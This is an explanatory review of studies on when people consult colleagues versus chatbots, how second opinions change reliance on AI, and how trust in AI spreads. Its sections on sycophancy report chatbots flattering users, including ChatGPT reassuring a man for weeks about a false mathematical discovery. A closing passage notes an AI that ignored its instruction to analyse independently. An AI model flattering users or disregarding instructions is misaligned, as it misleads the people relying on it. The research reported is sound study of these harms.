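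### Why students ask the source they trust less

People do not always consult the adviser they think is best. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI because those people had experience teaching the material. They expected AI to make things up and to be weak at mathematics. Yet they said they avoided the human experts and took their questions to AI.

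In this finding, *reliance* means going to a source for help, whether or not one follows the answer. A student could consult an AI often and still reject its mistakes.

The students' reasons had little to do with accuracy. An AI is available at two in the morning, and teaching assistants aren't. It doesn't get annoyed by basic questions, and nobody else finds out that the student needed to ask. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should" because it allowed them to check things privately. Another trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge but did not want to bother them.

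The same wait and embarrassment can deter an office worker from consulting someone. The worker bears both, while the firm gets most of the benefit when a consultation prevents a mistake. So a worker can have good personal reasons to skip a consultation that the employer would want to happen.

If this explanation is right, telling people that human experts are more reliable will not make them ask more often, because they already believe it. Making it easier to ask should work better. Pal and colleagues suggest anonymous channels for questions, and chatbots that help a student draft a question for a teaching assistant, but they have not tested either. Their evidence is also slight, because it comes from eight students in one field describing their own habits, and nobody recorded whom they actually asked.

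### Questions that no longer reach colleagues and classmates

People now take some questions to a chatbot first that they once asked each other. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that requests for help between students now often pass through AI. One said that a student who admits to struggling will probably be told to just ask ChatGPT. A more senior student missed the camaraderie of being stuck on an assignment together, but said that friends mostly don't ask each other for help when ChatGPT can solve the problem.

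Other students do ask a person but get a chatbot's answer anyway. A student who refuses to use these tools said that her friends send her code that ChatGPT wrote. Another admitted to putting classmates' questions into ChatGPT and passing on the replies, and her classmates thanked her warmly for them.

When someone asks another person for a second opinion on a chatbot's advice, a forwarded chatbot answer can be worse than a refusal. The copied answer adds no evidence, but the asker can't tell it from an independent one and so thinks that two advisers agree.

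Workplaces show a similar shift. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. A prominent theme in the interviews was that staff now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that they now ask Claude 80–90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster.

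The same employee also reported asking many more questions than before, so that 80–90% does not show how far questions to colleagues have fallen. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 50 questions in all. If 80% of them go to Claude, colleagues still get 10. About half of the interviewees said the way their team collaborated had not changed. The employees were also describing their own company's product, and their answers were not anonymous. People with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

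Sending routine questions to an AI and hard ones to colleagues could be an efficient way to consult people selectively. One employee had cut their dependence on the team by 80% but called the remaining 20% crucial. This approach depends on people sorting their questions correctly. Whether two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil looks like a routine question, so people would probably never check a wrong answer with a colleague.

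### The cost of admitting to AI use

People who ask a colleague to check a chatbot's answer usually reveal that they used one. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to judge them as less competent and less motivated, and others did judge them that way.

In the first experiment described in the researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants expected to look lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. In the second, observers judged AI users more harshly than employees who had used other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less willing to hire those who did. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*,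 a summary by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, AI users are also judged more harshly than people who ask a colleague for help, which can lead employees to hide their AI use.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code with different accounts of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

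Students feel this pressure too. Seven of the 17 students Hou and colleagues interviewed brought up shame or stigma about AI use without being asked about it. One said that in a seminar that allowed ChatGPT, about half the students were afraid to use it in front of others, although they used it at home.

A worker who hides their use of a chatbot can still get a useful check. If they ask a colleague only, "What share of South Americans live in Brazil?", they get an independent opinion, which is often the better kind. But if they hand over the chatbot's draft as their own, the colleague may assume that they looked up the figures, and miss a mistake that the colleague would have looked for in a chatbot's text. Another worker may ask nobody, to avoid the awkwardness. None of these experiments measured how often people make each choice, so the effect on consultation is an inference from how people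 expect others to judge them.

### Flattering chatbots

A chatbot may also make asking another person seem unnecessary by telling users they are right. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

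The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. In another, 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, participants who got the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the imagined conflict and one point in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 points in the imagined conflict and 0.49 in the real one. They trusted the flattering AI more and rated its answers as better. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds less willingness to repair the conflict.

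Flattery may not explain all of that gap. In the imagined conflicts, the comparison group read a response that sided with the forum against them, so criticism may have lowered their ratings as much as flattery raised the others'. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that laid out several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks of conversations, people with the flattering chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, though they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. A friend might well have challenged them too, so someone who talks to a flattering chatbot instead of a friend may still end up more certain than if they had talked to the friend.

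Ibrahim and colleagues also come closest to testing whether flattery discourages people from asking someone else. They had 592 people describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally take it to. After discussing the problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot, participants rated how a conversation with that person would go. The flattered group felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The effects were small. The standardised difference in the feeling of having talked enough was 0.26, so a random member of the flattered group would report more of it than a random member of the neutral group about 57% of the time.

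In the three-week trial, 1,364 people either had no chatbot or held 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Most people still preferred advice from friends and family, but the gap between that preference and their inclination to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but found that time slightly less satisfying. The trial shows a change in inclination, but the researchers did not report whether participants took fewer problems to a confidant. The conversations were about personal matters, where people want understanding as well as information. Flattery may matter less for a factual question, such as one about population.

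Letting people choose between chatbots would not solve the problem, because many pick the flattering one. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those people were especially likely to say they preferred it because it understood them best.

### When an outside view comes late

In a few reported cases, a chatbot kept encouraging someone for weeks. One of the best documented is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, whose ChatGPT transcript Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed for *The New York Times* in August 2025. Over three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with dangerous implications for computer security. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing this after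 he described the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being true close to zero.

Brooks checked far more often than most people would, but he almost always asked the chatbot that had made the error. Fifty answers from one chatbot in one long conversation have highly correlated errors, so the later answers add little to the first. The useful second opinion in this case came from another AI, which had not helped develop the idea.

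Such a case shows that a false belief can survive weeks of checking, but not how often this happens. Reporters hear about conversations that went badly, and can reconstruct them only if someone kept the transcript and agreed to share it. If a friend talks someone out of a similar idea on the second day, reporters have nothing to write about. In most published cases, the outside view would therefore come late, even if early ones were far more common. Estimating the frequency would require following a representative sample of users from before any false belief took hold. Chat logs alone would not be enough, because they leave out most of what users say to friends and family.

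### Whether people ask when they most need to

Low rates of asking another person would matter less if people asked mainly when the AI was wrong. Doubt seems to prompt checking. Many of Yazan and colleagues' participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, and participants were more likely to open a non-AI page when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Yet they were no more likely to open an outside source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and they doubted its right answers about as often as its wrong ones.

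Fluent answers help explain why. In the South American population experiment, people were much less likely to write down a follow-up question when a wrong answer came with an explanation. Yazan and colleagues also cite work by Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several said that its answers "sounded reasonable". Already having their own answer may affect people similarly, since radiologists asked colleagues less after recording a first answer. People who feel sure have little reason to go to the trouble of asking someone else, though none of these findings directly measures how confidence affects whether they ask.

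The break-even rule shows how much the timing matters. Suppose people ask *m* times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and that *x* and *y* now describe the effect of consulting on the questions where they do ask. Consultation then improves accuracy only if

*a* < *mx*/(*mx* + *y*).

With *x* still at 30 points and *y* at 10, if people ask equally often about right and wrong answers, *m* is 1 and consultation helps when the AI is less than 75% accurate. If they ask three times as often about wrong answers as about right ones, that limit rises to 90%. If convincing errors make them ask only half as often about wrong answers, it falls to 60%. How often people ask overall changes the size of the gain or loss, but not whether consultation helps or hurts.

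For web pages, Yazan's results suggest an *m* close to 1. Requests to colleagues might do better, since people may save their hardest questions for them, or worse, since asking a colleague takes more courage than opening a tab. People can avoid depending on doubt by deciding beforehand which answers to check with someone else, such as every figure that determines where staff will go. The office worker would then ask about Brazil even though the chatbot's answer sounded fine.

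## How decision-makers use a human opinion shown beside the AI's

After asking a colleague, the office worker must decide how to use both the colleague's answer and the chatbot's. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this step more directly than any other study, in three experiments that showed people an AI's answer and a second opinion side by side.

In all three, people recruited online judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, and the reviewer's star rating determined the right answer. An AI's verdict appeared beside each review and was right on 15 of the 20. The researchers used a fallible AI so that they could measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Participants earned $1.20, plus five cents for each correct answer if they got more than 65% right. Someone who always copied the AI would have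 scored 75% and earned the bonus.

### A stranger's verdict on every review

The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other three also saw the verdict of a "peer", one of 34 workers who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers. The peers' verdicts came without reasons. One group's peers were the three workers who had agreed with the AI most often, another's were three who had agreed about half the time, and the third's were the three who had agreed least.

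The peers who agreed with the AI less often were also worse at judging film reviews. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and the rest of this table can be worked out from those rates.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Peers' own accuracy | AI right when they agreed | AI right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 80% | 57% |
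| Medium agreement | 51% | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The low-agreement peers did worse than chance, and their disagreement was almost no evidence that the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 74% of the reviews they disputed and on 75% of all reviews. Even the high-agreement peers were wrong in most of their disputes with the AI. A participant who knew these figures but had not read the review should have sided with the AI every time.

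In all three groups with peers, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose. With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 11.97 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.10. The paper prints both figures with a percent sign, but its standardised effect sizes (0.26 and 0.14) show that they are percentage points. With low-agreement peers, the effect sizes were 0.44 and 0.22, which works out at roughly 20 points less over-reliance and 10 points more under-reliance. These peers were the least accurate, yet they changed participants' behaviour most. Participants' accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

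The next table shows where these changes came from. It gives the chance that a typical participant followed the AI on a typical review, estimated with a statistical model of the individual decisions. The ranges cover the three sets of peers.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83–84% | 64–71% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

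Disagreement from a peer led people to abandon the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right. People never followed the AI more because a peer agreed with it, although agreement between two independent advisers should raise confidence in both. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less even if the peer agreed with it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used the rate of agreement to judge how good the AI was overall, and then trusted all its answers less. This would explain why a peer's support on one review did not undo the doubt that the same peers had raised on others. The shortcut is sensible when the peers are good judges, but when they are right 42% of the time, it lowers trust in the AI because of a less accurate adviser. The researchers point out that someone could exploit this by supplying "adversarial" second opinions to turn people away from a trustworthy AI.

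Participants must have used some judgement in deciding when to follow the peers, though. The low-agreement peers disputed 69% of the AI's right answers and 73% of its wrong ones. If participants had switched to the peer's answer in a fixed share of disputes, under-reliance would have risen by nearly as much as over-reliance fell. It rose by only about half as much.

Participants spent an average of about five to eight seconds on each review, and half finished the whole experiment in under three minutes. Eight seconds is too short to read 280 words, so most of them were probably skimming for a telling phrase. Those who saw medium- or low-agreement peers took longer per review than those who saw no peer or a high-agreement one, which suggests that conflict prompted them to look again.

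Participants also rated their confidence in each decision on a seven-point scale. They were more confident in their correct answers with low-agreement peers than with high-agreement peers or no peers, which is odd because the low-agreement peers were the worst. Perhaps siding with one adviser against another makes an answer feel more like one's own, but the experiment did not test this. Confidence in wrong answers did not differ significantly between any two groups.

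The very small p-values make the main results look more certain than they are. The over-reliance figures come from only the five reviews that the AI got wrong. The main tests also treated all 8,560 decisions as independent, although each person made 20 of them and one person's decisions tend to be similar. The model behind the second table accounts for this similarity and still shows a clear effect of dissent.

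### The same opinion, labelled as an AI's

Earlier research found that people sometimes use advice more when they think a human gave it, and sometimes when they think an AI did. So in their second experiment, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues reused the same peers' verdicts but told half of the people who saw them that the verdicts came from another AI, trained with a different algorithm.

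Labelling the second opinions as a person's or an AI's made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and over-reliance fell in all but the group that saw high-agreement opinions labelled as an AI's. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a 2026 paper on personalised AI advice, cites a study of radiologists with a similar result. They rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as an AI's, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

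This does not show that a second AI can replace a colleague. The experiment changed only what participants believed about the source of the opinions, not the opinions themselves. A real second AI would make different mistakes from a human, and its mistakes might overlap more with the first AI's. The "peer" was also an anonymous stranger, so participants had no particular reason to value that person's view over a machine's. Workers might well give more weight to a colleague they have known for years.

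Results for second opinions were also worse in the second experiment than in the first. Two of the four groups shown second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group shown none. One saw high-agreement opinions labelled as an AI's, and the other saw low-agreement opinions labelled as a person's. Neither of the remaining two groups was significantly more accurate.

### Opinions only on request

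Many of the harmful second opinions contradicted correct AI advice. If people can sense when the AI is wrong, they might avoid these by asking for a second opinion only when they doubt the advice. In the third experiment, 336 people did the same task, but those in the high- and low-agreement groups saw a peer's verdict only if they clicked a "Request" button.

Only 34% of the high-agreement group and 39% of the low-agreement group asked for another person's opinion even once in 20 reviews, although asking took one click and caused no embarrassment. Those who did ask did so on roughly 40% to 50% of reviews. Across everyone who could ask, that comes to about one review in six.

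Askers timed their requests only slightly better than chance. Those in the high-agreement group requested an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43% and 37%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The ratio of the two rates, which is *m* in the version of the break-even rule that allows for timing, was therefore about 1.1. This is close to the value for opening web pages in the study by Yazan and colleagues, and far too low to filter out the bad dissents.

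Taken as a whole, the two groups under-relied on the AI more than the group without the button did, but over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the optional second opinions avoided the extra decision time of the compulsory ones.

An exploratory analysis of the people who asked at least once gave a more hopeful result. Askers had less education and less knowledge of programming on average than non-askers, so comparing them with the whole control group would have been misleading. Lu and colleagues instead paired each of the 31 askers in the high-agreement group with a control participant who gave similar answers on age, gender, education, programming and a short reasoning test. Over-reliance was significantly lower among the askers (0.47) than among their matches (0.61), and under-reliance was not significantly higher. The askers were right 73% of the time and their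 matches 69%, but this difference was not significant, and the askers would have reached 75% by copying the AI.

The 44 askers in the low-agreement group also over-relied on the AI less than their matches did, but they under-relied on it more. Asking therefore appeared to help only when the peers were reasonably good.

Even that benefit may reflect who chose to ask. People who click for another opinion on a task that pays a few cents may be more careful than those who do not, and careful people would have caught more of the AI's errors without help. The matching could balance only traits the survey measured, and the survey did not measure care directly. The control group presumably included careful people too, but they had no button to click, so the researchers could not identify them. The sample was also small. Thirty-one people judging five reviews each made 155 decisions about wrong advice,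 so the drop from 0.61 to 0.47 amounts to about 22 decisions.

The matched result also does not fit well with the result for the whole group. The published averages imply that under-reliance was about 20% among the 31 askers and 21% among their matches, so asking does not seem to have made them reject more good advice. Yet under-reliance was significantly higher in the whole high-agreement group than in the control group. The rise would then have to come from the people who never asked, who saw exactly what the control group saw apart from a button they did not press. The button alone may have made them warier, but the groups may also have differed by chance. Chance could also have produced some of the fall among the 31 pairs.

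An experiment could separate the effect of the opinion from the effect of being the sort of person who asks for one. Researchers would let everyone request opinions but grant only a random half of the requests. Everyone compared would have wanted an opinion at that moment, but only some would have received one.

### How accurate the AI can be before second opinions do harm

The first experiment supplies real values for the break-even rule worked out earlier. With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 11.97 points (*x*) and under-reliance rose by 6.10 (*y*), so consultation improves accuracy only if

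*a* < 11.97/(11.97 + 6.10) = 0.66.

On these figures, a second opinion on every question helps when the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. The next table shows what would happen over 100 decisions if *x* and *y* stayed the same while the AI's accuracy changed.

| AI's accuracy | Errors avoided | Errors added | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 3.7 | +1.1 |
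| 75% | 3.0 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 5.5 | −4.3 |
| 97% | 0.4 | 5.9 | −5.6 |

The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time. At that accuracy, the rule predicts a loss of 1.6 points, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that second opinions are more likely to lower accuracy the better the AI is.

The 66% threshold is a rough estimate. If the groups were equal in size, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 50% to 80%, and the true uncertainty is wider because each person made 20 decisions. It is therefore unclear whether the second opinions did any harm when the AI was right 75% of the time. The case for expecting harm is stronger for an AI that is right 90% of the time, since 90% is above the 50% to 80% range, if people would respond to dissent in the same way.

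If people asked 1.1 times as often about wrong answers as about right ones, as they did in the third experiment, the threshold would rise only from 66% to about 68%. It depends much more on how bad each kind of error is. If following a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold becomes 91%.

### Stronger systems and harder decisions

The AI in these experiments was a small language model that the researchers had trained on 5,000 film reviews. Current chatbots would label such reviews far more accurately. If people using them still abandoned correct answers whenever a stranger disagreed, routine second opinions on this task would mostly add errors.

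However, the AI's accuracy matters only on the questions that people take to someone else. A second opinion could still help on questions as hard as those that Steyvers and colleagues used, which the models answered correctly only about half the time.

The values of *x* and *y* would also change with a stronger system. People who have seen an AI be right for months may give less weight to one dissent, which would shrink both. The AI's remaining errors are also likely to be on difficult cases that colleagues get wrong too, so colleagues would dispute fewer of them and *x* would shrink further. But colleagues would seldom dispute the easy answers, which would keep *y* low. The net effect can't be estimated from film reviews.

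The quality of the second adviser matters at least as much. The 34 workers in the earlier round averaged 64% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. Suppose instead that an expert disputes 80% of an AI's errors and only 4% of its correct answers. A decision-maker who sided with this expert in a fixed share of disputes would become more accurate if the AI was right less than 95% of the time. For the high-agreement peers in the experiment, the same calculation gives a threshold of 69%, close to the 66% that participants achieved. This suggests the threshold depended largely on how good the peers' dissents were.

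The task also left out the facts and reasons a colleague can supply. Lu and colleagues recommend adding reasons to second opinions and helping people work out which adviser is right when the two conflict, but they tested neither. Their participants had little at stake. People with more at stake, such as those deciding where to send staff, would presumably spend more than eight seconds on the question.

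The results probably apply best to work like the experiments, such as labelling data for AI training or moderating posts quickly. In such jobs, a colleague's verdict may already appear on screen, without explanation, beside the AI's. Of the ways to use that verdict, showing it on every item has the least support from these experiments, unless the AI is poor or its errors have serious consequences.

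### What other people say about the AI

A colleague may also give an opinion about the chatbot rather than Brazil, such as "I use it for everything" or "I wouldn't trust it with figures". This can change how much the worker relies on every later answer, but it is not a second opinion because it does not answer the question.

In *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), participants solved mazes against the clock and could pay for help from an algorithm that they knew was imperfect. Learning that others had used the algorithm affected whether people adopted it more than learning how accurate it was. People who adopted it with no information about it became less mentally engaged and did worse at the mazes, while those who adopted it after hearing about other users were more engaged and did better. The researchers explain this by arguing that people need a reason to monitor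 an algorithm, but it is not obvious why other people's use of it would give them one.

*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024) tested the effect of adoption figures alone. In the experiment, 254 people were asked to forecast ten share prices. Before starting, they chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on an algorithm's. All were told that the algorithm had come within 10% of the real price in six out of ten cases. One group was also told that few earlier participants had used it, and the other group that most had.

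| | Heard that few had used it | Heard that most had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 52% | 65% |

Using the algorithm was the better choice because its forecasts missed by 8.6% on average, compared with 18.5% for people who relied on themselves. If both groups forecast equally well, the extra adoption prompted by the higher figure would lower the average error from about 13.3% to 12.0%.

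The adoption figures came from a pilot with 29 people, whom the researchers split by how much they liked engaging with technology. In the keener half 36% had used the algorithm, and in the less keen half 71% had. Each group in the main experiment heard one of these numbers. Both were true, but neither contained any information about how good the algorithm was. A firm that wanted to promote a bad algorithm could pick a favourable number in the same way, and nothing in the experiment suggests that people would resist it.

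Outside the laboratory, people hear about an AI mostly from others they know. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) reviews surveys in which word of mouth from peers strongly predicted students' intention to use chatbots, sometimes more strongly than wider social norms did. These surveys measure only intentions. Students who already like chatbots may also have friends who like them, so the surveys do not show how much enthusiasm passed from one student to another.

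### When trust and distrust spread through a team

A teammate's attitude can be more informative than an adoption figure, because the teammate has usually worked with the AI. *TIP* (2023), a study of teams of people and robots, separated a person's own experience with a drone from a teammate's report about it. Two people each searched for threats with the help of one of two drones. After every session, each person rated their trust in the drone they had just used from 0 to 1 and passed the score to the other, who then updated their trust in that drone without having just worked with it. Sharing a score can be an efficient way to share experience, but it leaves out what the drone did to earn it, so the listener cannot tell whether a rating reflects ten sessions or a single bad mistake.

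People consider whose opinion they are seeing. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment and a second study with a physically embodied AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own, but the link disappeared when participants saw the teammate as less trustworthy. Discounting opinions this way is useful, but it selects for the wrong quality, because an honest, kind and reliable colleague can still know very little about where a chatbot goes wrong.

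Distrust of an AI may spread more easily than trust. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To*, found this pattern both within a team and from one team to another. They put 40 people into pairs of linked teams, each with two humans and an AI, to fly simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. People formed their view of their own team's AI largely by working with it. Hearsay had more influence on their view of the other team's AI, particularly hearsay that it could not be trusted. People also favoured their own team when judging whether to trust the person passing on an opinion.

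The experiment had only about ten pairs of teams, with four people in each pair, so the size of the difference between trust and distrust is very uncertain. Its direction is plausible because an embarrassing mistake is easier to retell than a year of correct answers. If the difference holds in workplaces, people who have never used a system would tend to hear mostly about its failures.

### Whether opinions about the AI bring trust closer to its accuracy

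An opinion about the AI in general tends to affect how people treat both its right and wrong answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people with high trust in an assistant accept more of its wrong recommendations, and people with low trust reject more of its right ones. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues partly supports this. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they followed its verdicts (correlation 0.43) and the less they used the underlying documents (correlation −0.29). So a colleague's endorsement of the AI could make someone more likely to accept its answers and less likely to check them.

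If a general warning has the same effect on right and wrong answers, *x* equals *y* in the break-even rule, and the warning improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions only if the AI is right less than half the time. Suppose a warning makes a worker 10 points less likely to follow a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Over 100 questions, the worker avoids one error and makes nine new ones. A general endorsement of the same strength would add one error and avoid nine. This favours endorsing any reasonably accurate AI, at least when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the warning reduces total harm for any AI that is right less than about 91% of the time.

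The experiments do not show that social information brings trust closer to an AI's real accuracy. In the share-price study, the high adoption figure improved people's choices only because the algorithm was better than they were. The low figure, which was equally true, discouraged them from using it. To find out whether people can tell a deserved reputation from an undeserved one, researchers would have to give some participants a good AI and others a bad one, then praise the AI to some people in each group and warn the others about it.

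Specific opinions should help a worker more than general ones. Hearing "Don't trust it" makes the worker rely less on everything the chatbot produces. Hearing "It got three of our regional totals wrong last month" lowers reliance mainly on regional totals, where the chatbot may well be right less than half the time, and leaves the worker free to use the rest. The worker also learns from the specific warning which answers to bring to a colleague, such as the share of South Americans who live in Brazil.

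## How independent the second opinion is

A colleague's answer about regional totals is a weaker check if it depends on the chatbot's. The colleague may see the chatbot's answer before judging, hear it from a worker who already believes it, or ask the same chatbot or a similar one.

### Seeing the AI's answer before judging

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if experts see an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave a verdict on every finding. Eleven radiologists saw these verdicts alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer first, then saw the verdicts and could revise.

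| | Saw the AI's verdicts from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The differences are small and, with 19 participants, uncertain. If they are accurate, answering first lowers the error rate by 4 points when the AI is wrong and raises it by 2 points when the AI is right. By the break-even rule, answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 67% of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings, and the radiologists who saw its verdicts from the start were slightly more accurate overall,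 at 91% compared with 90%.

The radiologists seldom changed an answer once they had recorded it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. They also seemed less inclined to involve a colleague when they and the AI disagreed. Radiologists could tick a box if they would want a second opinion on a finding in their daily work. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who answered first ticked the box 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the other group. The gap is within the margin of error, and ticking a box takes less effort than finding a colleague. But committing to an answer may remove some of the doubt that leads people to seek a second opinion.

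If these radiologists had been advising someone else, those who answered before seeing the AI's verdicts would have given close to independent opinions, because they hardly revised their answers. They contradicted 66% of the AI's errors and 6% of its right answers. The radiologists who saw the verdicts from the start contradicted 62% and 4%. They therefore disagreed with the AI about 6% less often when it was wrong and a third less often when it was right. Random copying would have reduced both kinds of disagreement in the same proportion, so the radiologists may have deferred mainly when they were unsure. Rounded figures from 19 people cannot establish this, but seeing the AI's answer may damage an expert's second opinion less than it would if experts copied the AI at random.

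Less experienced advisers probably lose more of their independence when they see the AI's advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), with and without an AI. Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

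*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports a similar loss among online workers, who judged 3,957 questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, panels of three workers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. When Sonnet showed them three candidate answers, this fell to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Google's Gemini, accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Accuracy across all questions changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with the two kinds of help. The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused all of the drop on the questions the AI got wrong.

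Showing workers alternative answers did not solve the problem. On two of the eight sets of questions, the researchers looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. Workers who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time, although the list was in random order and Sonnet's top answer was not marked.

### Whether the decision-maker should answer first

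*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could read the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%. The difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI's analysis from the start scored 8.9 points higher.

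These doctors were more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists. Among those who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. Their AI may have been more persuasive than the X-ray tool because it gave reasons and compared its analysis with the doctor's, while the X-ray tool gave only verdicts and confidence scores.

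Both experiments used an AI that scored at least as well as the people it advised, which is when deferring to it helps, so they are poor evidence about what to do with a weaker AI. The trial's outcomes also did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

Reading order also affects how much weight people give an AI's answer relative to human opinions. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate four products after reading some customer reviews and an AI summary, in either order. The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether read first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

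This is some reassurance for a worker who has already read the chatbot's answer, since other people's opinions can still change their mind. But the participants read reviews from several customers who had bought the product, and one colleague's verdict, given without reasons, may carry less weight. The ratings also had no right answer, so the experiment shows which source influenced people, not whether they judged well.

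The colleague has more reason than the worker to answer first, because doing so keeps the colleague's opinion independent. Answering first need not take longer, since both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But it may make the colleague a worse reviewer of the chatbot's draft. If people seldom revise an answer they have recorded, a colleague who has already given a figure may defend it even when the draft is right.

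### Hearing the answer from someone who believes it

A worker who asks "It's about two thirds, isn't it?" reveals both the chatbot's answer and their own belief in it. The clearest measurements of how this affects an adviser come from studies of AI advisers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors answered first, then pasted their answers into the AI with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it had not.

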